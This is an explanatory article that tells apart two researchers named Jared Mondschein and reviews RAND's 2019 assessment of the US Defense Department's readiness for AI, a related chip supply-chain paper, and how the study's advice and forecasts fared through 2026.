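# Two researchers named Jared Mondschein: US defence AI at RAND and the US–Australia alliance in Sydney

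## Who are the two Jared Mondscheins?

Two researchers named Jared Mondschein work on American foreign and security policy. One is a chemist at the American research institution RAND who co-wrote its 2019 study of how ready the US Department of Defense (DoD) was for artificial intelligence. The other is Director of Research at the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney, Australia, where he comments on US politics and the US–Australia alliance.

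Their official biographies share little besides the name. The scientist's RAND staff page, *Jared Mondschein*, lists a doctorate in chemistry from Penn State University and a bachelor's degree in the same subject from Union College. In July 2026, RAND still listed him as a physical scientist and as a professor of policy analysis at its graduate school. The analyst's United States Studies Centre page, *Jared Mondschein*, lists a bachelor's degree in government and international affairs from Skidmore College in New York and a master's in international relations from King's College London. He worked as an assistant editor at a policy journal in Beijing, an editorial assistant at *Foreign Policy* magazine and a research associate in Asia studies at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He then covered cross-border tax for Bloomberg BNA in Washington. An older Sydney Business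 Insights profile, *Jared Mondschein*, lists him as a research associate on US–Australian economic relations at the centre, so he was promoted to his present post from within.

The dates rule out a single chemist who changed careers and countries. In July 2026, the USSC's author list for Green, Mondschein and colleagues named the analyst as Director of Research, while RAND listed the scientist. On 12 February 2022, the Australian comment site Open Forum ran an article on commercialising Australian research by a Jared Mondschein, almost certainly the analyst given the subject. RAND published the scientist's paper on military microchips sixteen days later.

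### Why readers confuse them

RAND describes its scientist's field as the intersection of emerging technologies and foreign policy, which would also describe much of what the USSC publishes. Both men write for general readers. The scientist has appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Hill*, and the analyst in *Foreign Policy*, on CNN and the BBC, and in the main Australian newspapers. Catalogues often give only the name. APO, an Australian library of policy research, lists the analyst's election reports on a page titled simply *Jared Mondschein*. The employer printed with an article is a much better clue than the country, because RAND also has an Australian arm.

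Job titles help a little in telling the two apart. The United States Studies Centre's staff page, *Resident experts*, lists other people under "Emerging Technology", while the Sydney Mondschein's title covers research across the whole centre.

The two men's institutions differ more than their subjects do. RAND is a nonprofit, founded after the Second World War, that does research for government and other clients. It had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue when its chief executive had been in the job about a year, according to ChinaTalk's interview with him, *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) is a research and teaching centre at the University of Sydney that explains American politics and policy to Australians. Its work includes AI. In May 2026 it hosted a dialogue on Australia's role in AI with two Australian government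 departments, according to its *Student internships* page.

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which is relevant to the scientist's 2019 study, was the office that the DoD set up in 2018 to spread AI across the department. The analyst comments on AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. Its first pillar is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Under the second, the three countries develop advanced military technology together, including AI.

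### The scientist's work on microchips

Apart from the 2019 study, the scientist's most substantial work on technology concerns supply chains. In 2021 he and ten others wrote a RAND report, *Managing Risk in Globalized Supply Chains*. *Securing the Microelectronics Supply Chain* (Mondschein, Welburn and Gonzales, 2022) is narrower and covers the chips inside American weapons and military computers. It sets out four questions that the three researchers thought the DoD had to answer before it could make sensible policy. Jonathan Welburn studies systemic economic risk at RAND, and Daniel Gonzales works on military communications and cybersecurity.

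They started from the long decline in the US share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, which fell from about 38 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020, and cited a forecast of less than 10 percent by 2030. A new chip factory, or foundry, can cost up to $20 billion. According to the estimates they collected, Chinese subsidies covered as much as 30 to 40 percent of that cost, and South Korean and Taiwanese subsidies covered about 25 to 30 percent. American state and local governments typically offered 10 to 15 percent, and the federal government had traditionally given manufacturers no direct incentive.

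The three authors first asked why the DoD needs supply chain risk management, the routine work of finding out who makes each part, what could go wrong there and what to do about it. They based their case on how concentrated production is. Using financial data, they calculated that Taiwan's TSMC held 71 percent of the market for making chips for other firms. They then reviewed past shocks. The 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped a Sony factory that made image sensors for the iPhone. Floods the same year hit Thailand, which made 40 percent of the world's hard drives. A 2012 cyberattack destroyed tens of thousands of drives at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which bought 50,000 replacements at once and caused another shortage. Moving production to the US or its allies would protect against a foreign government cutting off supply, but much less against an earthquake or a cyberattack. For those cases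 they preferred better information and planning, which they also judged more feasible than reversing the pattern of world trade.

The next question was whether the DoD needs the newest chips or could accept a lag of several generations in return for a supplier it trusts. Engineers label each generation by a "node size" in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and a smaller number means a denser and more efficient chip. The answer depends on the use:

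- AI needs chips below 10 nm. In 2021 only TSMC and Samsung had managed to make them, both of them foreign firms. The DoD's earlier route to the most advanced chips had run through IBM and then GlobalFoundries, which gave up on going below 12 nm.
- Many military radios and sensors use chips between 14 and 100 nm, and electronics hardened against radiation in space use older designs still. American factories can make these.
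- Some parts are so old that no company sells them, because a weapon can stay in service far longer than a commercial product. The DoD has a foundry of its own for those.

So the department could tolerate a lag in much of its equipment, but not in AI, where Mondschein and colleagues called access to the most advanced chips "critical" to keeping a technological lead. They also warned against neglecting older chips. They did not estimate how much of the DoD's demand falls into each group, which a planner would need to know to decide how much to pay for trusted access to the newest chips.

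Their third question was about organisation, and they answered it more bluntly. Responsibility for supply chain risk lay with the chief information officer, two under secretaries, the heads of the DoD's components and the secretaries of the armed services. Separate policies governed purchasing, counterfeit parts, secure networks and cybersecurity, and some were too vague to enforce. As a result, the officials who buy equipment often did not know that the department already had laboratories to test suspect chips, or lists of certified suppliers. They suggested a single coordinating body to train buyers and share information. This modest proposal was probably the one in the paper that the DoD could most easily have carried out alone.

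The paper's last topic is the mix of policies for the whole industry. Some promote American chipmaking, such as research grants and factory subsidies, while others protect it, such as export controls and the screening of foreign investment. Each has drawbacks. Efforts to stop the theft of research, for example, might also cut American scientists off from foreign talent. The DoD buys less than 1 percent of the world's chips, so it has little power to move the market by itself. When the paper was finished, in December 2021, the government had not published a microelectronics strategy. Nobody had defined which parts of the industry the country had to keep at home, so nobody could measure whether the policies were working.

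The paper is short and mostly compiles other people's figures, and its authors presented it as a first attempt. It is valuable because it separates problems that people in the debate at the time tended to lump together as a need for more factories.

In an article for *The Hill* that October, the scientist made the same point to a wider audience. Congress had by then passed the CHIPS Act, which pays companies to build chip factories in the US. RAND's reprint of the article, *The CHIPS Act Alone Won't Secure U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2022), identifies the author as a RAND physical scientist who studies semiconductor supply chains. He welcomed the Act, which forecasters expected to add more than a million wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month to American capacity. But he argued that the US would still depend on foreign suppliers for years, because the government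 had to hire staff and choose projects, and companies had to train workers and build the plants. Even afterwards, the US might never replace every foreign part of the supply chain. The new plants also would not produce obsolete parts, since no commercial production line for them is profitable.

His main example was counterfeit chips. In 2012, a Senate committee found nearly 1,800 cases of them in defence equipment, from thermal weapon sights to aircraft. The DoD had improved its procedures since, but it still usually had to send a suspect chip to a laboratory, which is too slow for the volume of imports. He wanted the government to fund research on tools to spot bad chips early and in bulk, and on ways to collect and share data about suppliers, though he conceded that companies guard such data closely. The Senate's count was ten years old and he offered no newer one, so his evidence was stronger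 for the problem's existence than for its size.

### Chip policy since 2022

Later events have supported the argument about delay. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that the supply of AI chips now limits how fast companies can build computing capacity, because new factories take years. However, that shortage comes from a boom in demand for AI and has no bearing on counterfeits or old parts. The DoD's own access to chips remained enough of a problem for the US National Academies to devote a study to it, *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024).

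Export controls have changed more. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and in its last days it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited other countries' access to American AI chips as well. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in 2025. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says this causes trouble for allies in the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. *A Strategy of Extraction*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, is harsher. It argues that the administration sells access to chips deal by deal, without a coherent strategy, which makes it harder for firms to build resilient supply chains. Both are critics' accounts. The second resembles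 Mondschein and colleagues' complaint, made under a different president, that a set of policies had no agreed goal.

### The State Department posting

RAND says the scientist spent time on loan to the US State Department, in the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology and the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy. There, it says, he "led the development and implementation" of foreign policy on AI diplomacy, the supply of permanent magnets and strategic capital flows. RAND gives no dates, but the department opened the bureau in April 2022 and the envoy's office in January 2023, so at least part of the posting came after both of his chip pieces.

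Magnets are more closely related to chips than they look. The strongest ones contain rare earth metals, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) says are used in electric cars, wind turbines, AI data centres and defence equipment. Demand for these metals has doubled since 2015, and their supply is among the most geographically concentrated of any critical mineral. The danger of that concentration became clear in April 2025, when China restricted exports of heavy rare earths and permanent magnets. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes rapid disruption in allied defence supply chains and an American response that included billions of dollars in financing, a guaranteed minimum price and an agreement with Australia. Nothing links the scientist by name to any of those measures.

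The other two subjects are vaguer. "Strategic capital flows" normally refers to government control over investments that could transfer sensitive technology abroad. The meaning of "AI diplomacy" has changed with the administration. The Atlantic Council describes the emphasis under President Trump as exporting American AI to partner countries. The only evidence of the scientist's work on either subject is his employer's one-sentence summary, which supports that he held the posting and that it covered these subjects, but doesn't show which decisions were his.

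Searches by name turn up nothing he has published since 2022. He may still be writing, since officials often write without a byline, but a recent article on Trump or the alliance under the name Jared Mondschein is far more likely to be the Sydney analyst's.

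## What did the 2019 RAND study find about the Pentagon and AI?

The 2019 study grew out of section 238(e) of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which required the Department of Defense's senior official for AI to complete a study within a year. It had to cover advances in AI, the department's competitiveness and near-term steps to organise, hire and invest better. In December 2018 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, asked RAND for an independent assessment of these topics. A year later Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the department was badly placed to use AI widely.

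Danielle Tarraf led the project, and the scientist is listed ninth among the report's 24 authors. The researchers split into four sub-teams, but nothing found so far shows which one he joined or which pages he wrote. His chemistry training doesn't help identify his role, because the team's list of its technical fields, which runs from control theory to quantum physics, omits chemistry. The findings are the team's, so quoting them as his personal views would be a mistake.

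In January 2019 the team met the congressional staff who had drafted the section. The staff wanted to know whether the DoD was set up to build and buy AI. They already had plenty of reports on what AI could do and did not want another, though they thought some "myth busting" might help. Despite the word "competitiveness", they also did not want a comparison with rival powers. So the team asked how well placed the DoD was to build or acquire, test, field and sustain AI "at scale", meaning across the whole department and not just in pilot projects. They called this the DoD's posture.

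### How the team worked

Most of the evidence came from 68 interviews in government (59 of them inside the DoD) and 34 in industry and universities. The industry interviews included Amazon, Microsoft and Boeing, as well as hospitals and investment banks. The team chose banks because, like the DoD, they use AI for a wide range of tasks, and hospitals partly because, like the DoD, they run a mix of computer systems from different contractors. Interviewers took notes instead of recording and promised not to quote anyone, in the hope of franker answers.

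The study supplemented its interviews with six historical case studies of the DoD's experience with AI, software, cyber forces, drones, the 1970s "offset" strategy that relied on technologies such as stealth and GPS, and Big Safari, an Air Force office that buys reconnaissance equipment quickly. Two episodes from the history of AI served as warnings. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, promised computers that could see, hear, talk, plan and reason, which was far beyond the technology of the time. Officials and researchers on an earlier DARPA speech recognition project disagreed about whether it had succeeded, because nobody had fully specified the test at the start.

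The team also analysed the department's AI spending, but RAND did not publicly release the annex containing the results, so outsiders can't check that part of the work.

To organise all this, the researchers divided posture into six dimensions:

- Organisation: strategy, money, and who has the authority to do what.
- Advancement: research, prototypes and testing.
- Adoption: buying, fielding and maintaining the technology, and changing how people work so that they get the most from it.
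- Innovation: the department's internal culture and its ways of bringing in outside ideas and people.
- Data: the data themselves, the rules for collecting and using them, and the computing equipment they require.
- Talent: the people needed, and how to recruit, keep and promote them.

Only the data dimension is specific to AI. The staff had asked for a method that could be reused on other technologies.

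The team deliberately did not define AI. The 2019 act alone contained five definitions. When the researchers asked 21 interviewees whether the DoD needed a single definition, eleven said yes, six said no and four had mixed feelings.

### Three classes of military AI

Recognising cats in pictures from the web and finding missile launchers in satellite images during a battle are very different engineering problems, even though the two programs may look much alike to their users. The team identified four factors that account for the difference: how much control the operator has over the environment, how plentiful the data, computing power and communications are, how fast the system must respond, and how much damage a failure would do. These factors are independent in principle but tend to get harder together, so the team could sort military uses into three overlapping classes.

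| Class | Usual conditions | Example | Forecast for use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | Controlled setting, ample resources, slow pace, recoverable errors | Managing service members' health records | Up to 5 years |
| Mission-support AI | In between | Project Maven, which helps analysts search drone video | 5 to 10 years |
| Operational AI | Hostile setting, scarce resources, fast pace, costly errors | The Patriot air defence system | More than 10 years |

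Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) counted these periods from 2019 in a later summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, so the forecasts run to about 2024 for most office systems, to 2029 for most mission support, and past 2029 for most weapons.

The last forecast concerns the spread of newer techniques, above all deep learning, in which a layered network learns patterns from large sets of examples. It doesn't mean that the military would have no operational AI before 2029, since Patriot was already in service. The team expected individual systems to arrive sooner, particularly in digital fields such as electronic warfare. It also assumed that the DoD would start investing in all three classes at once and would pay for infrastructure and testing. The researchers called the forecasts a rule of thumb and based them on interviews, technical literature and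 their own judgement, without a statistical model. Government interviewees broadly supported the order of the forecasts. In 15 of the government interviews, people put office systems closest to deployment and weapons furthest away, while in three they saw easy gains in every class.

The long waits had several causes. Deep learning was brittle, and small, deliberate changes to an image could fool it. Engineers usually had to build each system for one task, and it often failed on others. Commercial systems also relied on a cloud connection for retraining, which a unit in the field may not have. Companies had built these systems to score well on measures that suited their own customers.

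That last problem involves precision, the share of a system's alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of real targets that it finds. Commercial search tools favour precision, as Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, told Congress in 2018. The team argued that recall matters more to an analyst hunting for missile launchers.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a set of satellite images contains 100 launchers. One system flags 60 objects, of which 57 are launchers, so its precision is 95 percent and its recall is 57 percent. Another flags 300 objects, of which 95 are launchers, so its precision is about 32 percent and its recall is 95 percent. The first system raises only three false alarms but misses 43 launchers, while the second misses five launchers and raises 205 false alarms. An analyst can dismiss false alarms by looking at the pictures, but a launcher that the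 system never flags may go unseen.

This only works if a person has time to check the alerts and does so. In this example, a weapon that fired at every alert without a check would hit 205 wrong objects, so the same technology can need a different balance in operational AI.

### Why testing was the central technical worry

The team's biggest technical concern was verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E), the checks that a system is built correctly and works as needed. Designers use verification and validation to decide whether they can trust their design. Managers use testing and evaluation to judge whether the product meets its requirements, and users draw on the results to decide whether to rely on it. The researchers wrote that the state of the art was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially where a failure could kill people.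 Tarraf told FedScoop that many applications "are not ready yet for prime time in safety-critical systems."

Engineers had two main ways to check a safety-critical control system. They could analyse it mathematically, which rarely works for large systems, or run many simulations, though it is hard to prove that these are numerous enough or include everything that matters in the real world. Machine learning makes both methods harder because the system's behaviour also depends on its training data. Somebody has to check that data too, and in 2019 nobody had settled what that check should involve. Two interviewees pointed out that engineers must repeat all these checks whenever they retrain the system.

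As a practical alternative, several people in industry suggested monitoring the system while it runs and switching it off if something goes wrong. Tarraf and colleagues were sceptical. Monitoring helps only if the operator notices the fault early enough, can tolerate the consequences and can do without the system. Those conditions often hold for a bank but probably not for a ship under missile attack.

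This was also among the better-supported findings. The problem came up in 16 government interviews, and five of the seven technical academics raised it unprompted or in discussion. One official guessed that the big AI companies had better private methods, but the companies' staff described the problem as unsolved.

### The verdict, dimension by dimension

The team judged the DoD's posture to be "significantly challenged across all dimensions". Defense News' *Does the Pentagon have a coherent strategy for AI?* reported this as a finding that the Pentagon had no coherent strategy, which is somewhat stronger than what the researchers wrote. They thought the department had an ambitious strategy but no way to measure progress and no organisation with enough power to carry it out.

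The JAIC was their main example. It had a department-wide job but could not direct spending or stop a project. The armed services were supposed to coordinate with it on any AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year, but it had no clear way to make them, and could do little more than keep a list. Interviewees disagreed about what the JAIC was for: some wanted a library of good practice, others an agency that reported directly to the top of the department. The services also had different priorities, with the Army's plan concentrating on the battlefield and the Air Force's on data and infrastructure. A captain co-led the Air Force's AI team, which the researchers took as a sign that the service was not making much effort to centralise.

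The team ended up treating advancement and adoption together, because developers train an AI system, deploy it, learn from its users and train it again, sometimes within days. The DoD usually developed a product, then bought it, then maintained it. A new purchasing route for software looked more suitable, but nobody had tried it on AI. Researchers in different military laboratories learned of each other's work mainly through personal contacts, and had little or no contact with the future users of their systems. Some of those users feared for their jobs, and others did not trust the technology. The team considered that distrust a valid concern, given the state of testing.

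The obstacles to innovation were mostly long-standing. Research projects were short, funding was inflexible, and contracting was too slow and costly for many start-ups. Some interviewees also thought the military's reputation put companies off.

The study found basic problems with the Pentagon's data. Many DoD programs kept only the data they needed at the time because storage was scarce. Owners often refused to share the data they had, either because they worried about security or because the data gave them influence. Even available data could be hard to interpret. The researchers gave the example of a database that records the number of tanks at a base, but not whether that means working tanks, tanks assigned to one unit or every tank on the site. Interviewees said an analyst might wait most of a year for access to data and then need up to six months to understand them. Project Maven and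 an early JAIC project to predict when equipment needs maintenance had both run into such problems.

The department had no job category for AI specialists, so it could not count them or plan their careers. It also hired slowly and paid less than technology companies. Interviewees were still optimistic that the mission and the difficulty of the problems would attract people.

The team gave no scores for any of this, so a reader can't tell from the public report how much worse the data were than, say, the hiring, and a later study would have no numbers to compare with. This is a little awkward because the team criticised the DoD for lacking baselines.

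### What the team recommended

The report contains 11 recommendations, four "strategic" and seven "tactical". They are easier to follow by purpose:

- Authority and planning: match the powers and resources of the AI organisations to their mission, write five-year plans with measurable goals for the JAIC and for each service's AI organisation, and regularly review all AI spending.
- Testing: advance the science and practice of VVT&E with industry and universities, and put money for it in every AI project's budget.
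- Contact between people: hold a regular workshop on the department's AI programmes, and bring researchers, developers and operators together.
- Data: treat data as a critical resource and share them more, and consider releasing some data sets to outside researchers.
- Talent: make it easier to move between civilian, reserve and active-duty posts and in and out of the department, and be more open about the work.

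The first recommendation, S-1, was the most contentious. The team offered two ways to carry it out. Option 1 would give the JAIC power over the armed services' AI budgets and workforce. The JAIC would then have the means to do its job, but the change would probably need an act of Congress. Congress had recently moved the other way with a reform that took effect in 2018, which broke up the Pentagon's central purchasing office and returned much of its authority to the services.

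Option 2 would work within the existing system. Each service would set up or strengthen its own central AI organisation, and the JAIC's director would chair a council with one representative from each. The council could not overrule a service, so the director would have to persuade the deputy secretary of defense, who can give orders, to do so. Under either option, the director would put the case to the deputy secretary's senior management forum at least once a year.

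The researchers based their argument for centralising largely on the experience of companies. Those that had spread AI successfully had usually started with a central team, support from the top and several years of funding, and one interviewee warned against decentralising too early. But the researchers admitted that the DoD resembles a conglomerate more than a single company, which weakens the comparison. They also described a fallback in which the JAIC would only set standards and collect good practice, though they thought progress would be slower.

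The researchers advised that, in its first five-year plan, the JAIC should concentrate on office systems, where the technology was ready, and use the time to fix the data and infrastructure that weapons would need later. They conceded that this was a less exciting goal. Two of their interviewees had felt pressure from senior officers to work only on operational AI.

### Limits and the sponsor's interest

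The study assumed that the DoD should spread AI as widely as it could. The JAIC told the team to leave out ethics because an advisory committee, the Defense Innovation Board, was already writing principles. The study also deliberately left out rival powers, but an amendment proposed in Congress in June 2019 would have added adversaries' comparative abilities in AI to the duties of the DoD's senior AI official (Congressional Record, 2019).

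The team did not interview the intelligence agencies or the national laboratories, both of which probably had relevant experience. It chose interviewees partly based on who was available, especially in industry. For each dimension, a single researcher did the detailed sorting of the interview notes, which kept the sorting consistent, but no one else independently repeated it.

A more pointed objection is that the JAIC commissioned a study whose central advice was to strengthen the JAIC. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) said the report "unsurprisingly" recommended more power for it. RAND's claim to independence does not fully answer this objection, because the centre that did the work exists to serve the DoD and depends on its funding.

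Still, there are reasons to think the advice was more than a favour to the sponsor. Congressional staff had insisted on an independent assessment. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, and three RAND colleagues reviewed the report. The researchers also criticised their sponsor, calling its mission too vague to plan around and reporting mixed support for its chosen projects. They suggested reviewing its performance after five years and expected it to close eventually if it succeeded. The findings on data and testing are more reliable than the case for a stronger JAIC, because people inside and outside the department described the same problems and the sponsor had less to gain from them.

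## What became of the study's advice and forecasts?

In its first public response, the Pentagon praised the study but made no commitments. Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer and the boss of the JAIC's director, called it a "thorough and thoughtful critique", Breaking Defense reported. He said he would weigh it along with advice from the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in the same 2019 act that led to the RAND study. RAND and both of these bodies had views on how the Pentagon should organise itself for AI, so it is hard to attribute any later reform to RAND alone.

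The defence press mostly reported the study's organisational criticisms. Inside Defense led with the missing goals and metrics and the JAIC's lack of authority. C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon lacks a coherent vision for AI* (2019) noted that the think tank CNAS had published its own plan for national AI policy at almost the same time, so Congress had plenty of proposals to choose from. FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report* contrasted RAND's caution with Lieutenant General Shanahan's prediction three months earlier that 2020 would be "a breakout year" for getting AI into use.

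Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), made the clearest documented use of the study. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review of AI for weapon systems, cites the study's findings that operational AI was unlikely to spread soon and that the DoD had no metrics to judge its progress. GAO also interviewed authors whose RAND work it reviewed but did not name them, so it is unclear whether the scientist was among them.

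### Who was in charge

RAND's most contentious recommendation was to give the AI organisations powers that matched their mission. The Pentagon took a step towards this in October 2019, after RAND's interviews had ended but before the study was published. The deputy secretary of defense made the JAIC's director the senior official for coordinating AI development, but Breaking Defense noted that the director could still only offer the armed services guidance.

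The larger change came in the defence authorisation act for 2021, which had the JAIC's director report directly to the deputy secretary for two years. The act also let the centre sign its own contracts, worth up to $75 million in total through fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's second *Artificial Intelligence* audit (2022), on the DoD's AI strategies and coordination.

This was broadly in line with RAND's advice, but neither of the study's two options proposed a new reporting line. Congress also did not give the JAIC the power over the services' AI budgets and workforce that Option 1 required. The National Security Commission on AI is a likelier source. In spring 2020 it recommended that the director report directly to the secretary of defense, as C4ISRNET's *Panel wants to double federal spending on AI* (2020) described. The commission had also decided not to wait for its final report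 in 2021 to give advice, partly because it was concerned about that year's budget and authorisation timetable. Congress chose the deputy secretary instead, but the idea is recognisably the commission's. RAND may have helped by documenting the problem.

The growth in the JAIC's budget is even weaker evidence of RAND's influence. The budget rose from $89 million in fiscal 2019 to $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021. Most of that increase came in 2020, and the DoD had asked for it months before RAND published the study.

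Option 2 included a council to bring the JAIC and the services together. By November 2021 the DoD had a similar but more elaborate structure, with an executive steering group, a working group and nine subcommittees. In March 2020 the steering group had settled on a single definition of AI for the department, a step on which RAND's interviewees had been split. But the 2019 act had required the senior AI official to convene people from across the department regularly, so the DoD could have built this structure without the study's advice.

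The JAIC became less like the organisation RAND wanted. In November 2020 it announced that it would build less itself and do more to help others, by providing technical services, contracting support and expertise. That is close to the fallback role in the study.

The JAIC did not keep that role for long either. In December 2021 the deputy secretary ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which started work in February 2022 and absorbed the JAIC that year. The CDAO also put the department's chief data officer and its Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, under the same leadership. RAND had expected the JAIC's role to evolve over ten years or more, until AI had spread so widely that a central office was unnecessary. Instead, the JAIC closed after about four years because of a reorganisation.

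The CDAO inherited the direct reporting line to the deputy secretary but lost it in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering. So the reform closest to RAND's first recommendation lasted less than five years. The change did not necessarily weaken the office, since an under secretary who cares about AI can do more for it than a deputy secretary with no time. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the CDAO a central part in a new AI strategy for the department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. Still, the office has changed its name, role and boss within six years, so it has had little chance to carry out the steady programme RAND had in mind.

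### Plans without measures

RAND wanted the JAIC and each service's AI organisation to write a five-year road map with a baseline and metrics. The department wrote many strategies after 2019, but few would meet that description. GAO's auditors checked nine AI-related strategies and plans in 2022. All nine had goals, but only one fully set out activities, milestones and performance measures, while the other eight did so in part. None fully described the money required or the risks of adopting AI, and four did not cover money at all.

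The DoD agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, including one to define outcomes and key performance indicators for AI. This is the strongest evidence of RAND's influence, because the auditors cited the 2019 study's finding that metrics were missing just before describing the recommendation. But they assessed the strategies against criteria GAO had developed in the 1990s, and would probably have reached the same view without RAND.

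The department issued a new strategy for data, analytics and AI in November 2023, which was again stronger on aims than on numbers. Hegseth's 2026 strategy is more concrete in that it names seven "pace-setting" projects and makes one leader accountable for each. That should make it easier to see whether a project has met its deadline, but it does not provide a baseline for the whole department.

RAND had also recommended a regular review of all AI spending. Congress asked for an inventory of AI activities in December 2020, and the JAIC delivered the first in April 2021. It listed 685 projects, including 232 from the Army and 215 from the Navy. It left out classified work and anything paid for from operations and maintenance funds. It also gave no total cost, because AI is usually a small part of a larger programme and the budget does not list it separately. RAND's researchers had run into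 the same difficulty two years earlier. Congress said it requested the inventory because the department's many AI programmes lacked coordination. RAND shared that concern but was not the first to raise it.

A few of the smaller recommendations are harder to judge. The JAIC held an AI symposium in 2021, which resembles the technical workshop RAND proposed. An Air Force laboratory for the U-2 spy plane put software developers alongside the aircraft's operators, which is the kind of connection RAND recommended, but the laboratory was already seeking official accreditation in 2019.

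### Testing, data and people

The department formally accepted the advice on testing early on. Its ethical principles of February 2020 require AI to be tested for its defined uses throughout its life, and require people to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The JAIC set up contracts through which other offices could buy testing services. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, also requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions, but that requirement dates from 2012 and so did not come from RAND. There is no public sign that the department adopted RAND's simplest proposal, a line for testing in the budget of every AI project.

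In 2022, JAIC officials were still telling GAO's auditors that the department should not quickly release a basic version of an AI system meant for combat, as software companies do with ordinary products. One gave the example of a targeting model whose failure leads to an attack on a civilian. A year later, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told a Senate subcommittee that the DoD should invest in general methods for evaluating AI systems before deployment. His testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), lists this among possible "moon shots", goals that nobody yet knows how to reach. He did not mention the 2019 study, but his testimony implies that the main technical problem it identified was still unsolved.

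Since then, policy has moved away from the study's advice. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons, by about half. RAND had named that office as one of the JAIC's main partners in improving AI testing. The January 2026 strategy lists testing and certification among the obstacles that can delay new AI, and requires the department to be able to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, in which a system does not do quite what its makers intended.

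RAND's researchers thought that nobody had the science to test properly, and shortening the approval process does not supply it. There is still a reasonable case for speed, because a slow process can leave soldiers with worse tools than their opponents. The researchers criticised slow contracting and hiring in the study, but they never treated testing as paperwork of that kind.

The DoD made more effort on data but achieved less than its strategies promised. It published a data strategy in 2020 and worked on a shared digital platform for building AI, the Joint Common Foundation. Yet in 2022 GAO still listed usable data among the main challenges. Software that detects enemy submarines, for instance, needs many pictures of different submarines, and somebody has to label each one. GAO thought it was too soon to tell whether the department's measures were working. Four years later, Hegseth's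 strategy again ordered officials to share data, and required them to justify any refusal. This suggests that the department had still not adopted RAND's advice to treat data as a common resource.

Recruitment and careers followed a similar course. Congress ordered an AI education strategy in an act it finished the same week RAND published the study, so it cannot have got the idea from there. The DoD produced the strategy in 2020. RAND's more basic complaint was that the department could not identify its AI specialists. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of the AI workforce, found that the department had only begun to identify them and urged it to update its staffing plan to match its other strategies.

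The Army created a career field for AI officers in December 2025, six years after RAND's interviewees said the idea was under consideration. In June 2025 it also commissioned four technology executives, including people from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as part-time reserve officers. RAND had called for this kind of movement of people between industry and the military, which it called "permeability", but four officers are a very small test of it. No evidence connects either step to the study.

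### The forecasts against events

RAND's forecasts concerned use across the whole department, so a successful trial doesn't count, and neither does a large contract.

The 2021 inventory shows how far off that was at the time. Research and development budgets paid for 602 of the 685 projects, and procurement budgets for only 83. The split is a rough guide, because the inventory missed systems that run on maintenance funds. The following year, officials from the Pentagon's research office told GAO's auditors that the department was just starting to explore deep learning and had none in use. That seems inconsistent with Project Maven, which was already in operation and almost certainly used deep learning for image recognition. If the research office did not know about this use, its statement is better evidence for RAND's point about central visibility than for RAND's forecast.

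Enterprise AI was due by 2024, but the clearest candidate, GenAI.mil, arrived about a year late. For most of 2023 and 2024, the DoD treated chatbots as something to study. A task force on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) worked from August 2023 to December 2024, and the Air Force opened its own chatbot as an experiment in June 2024. In December 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini model to its roughly three million civilian and military staff. By February 2026, the department was reporting more than 1.1 million individual users.

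That is well beyond a pilot. But a count of users includes anyone who logged in even once, and it doesn't measure how much work the tool does. The researchers also had in mind AI built into systems for finance, personnel and health records, which is somewhat different from a chatbot. There is no good public measure of progress on those systems, because the 2021 inventory did not sort projects by purpose. Purchasing also remained disjointed. In June 2023, GAO found no department-wide guidance on buying AI and warned of a "fragmented approach", according to Inside Defense. The forecast was therefore somewhat optimistic about the date, but not badly wrong.

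The forecast that **mission-support AI** would arrive between 2024 and 2029 looks good so far. RAND's example, Project Maven, has grown from a drone-video tool into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen and helps staff choose targets. In May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, said it had more than 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January. That same month, the DoD raised the spending limit on its main Maven contract, with the software company Palantir, to almost $1.3 billion.

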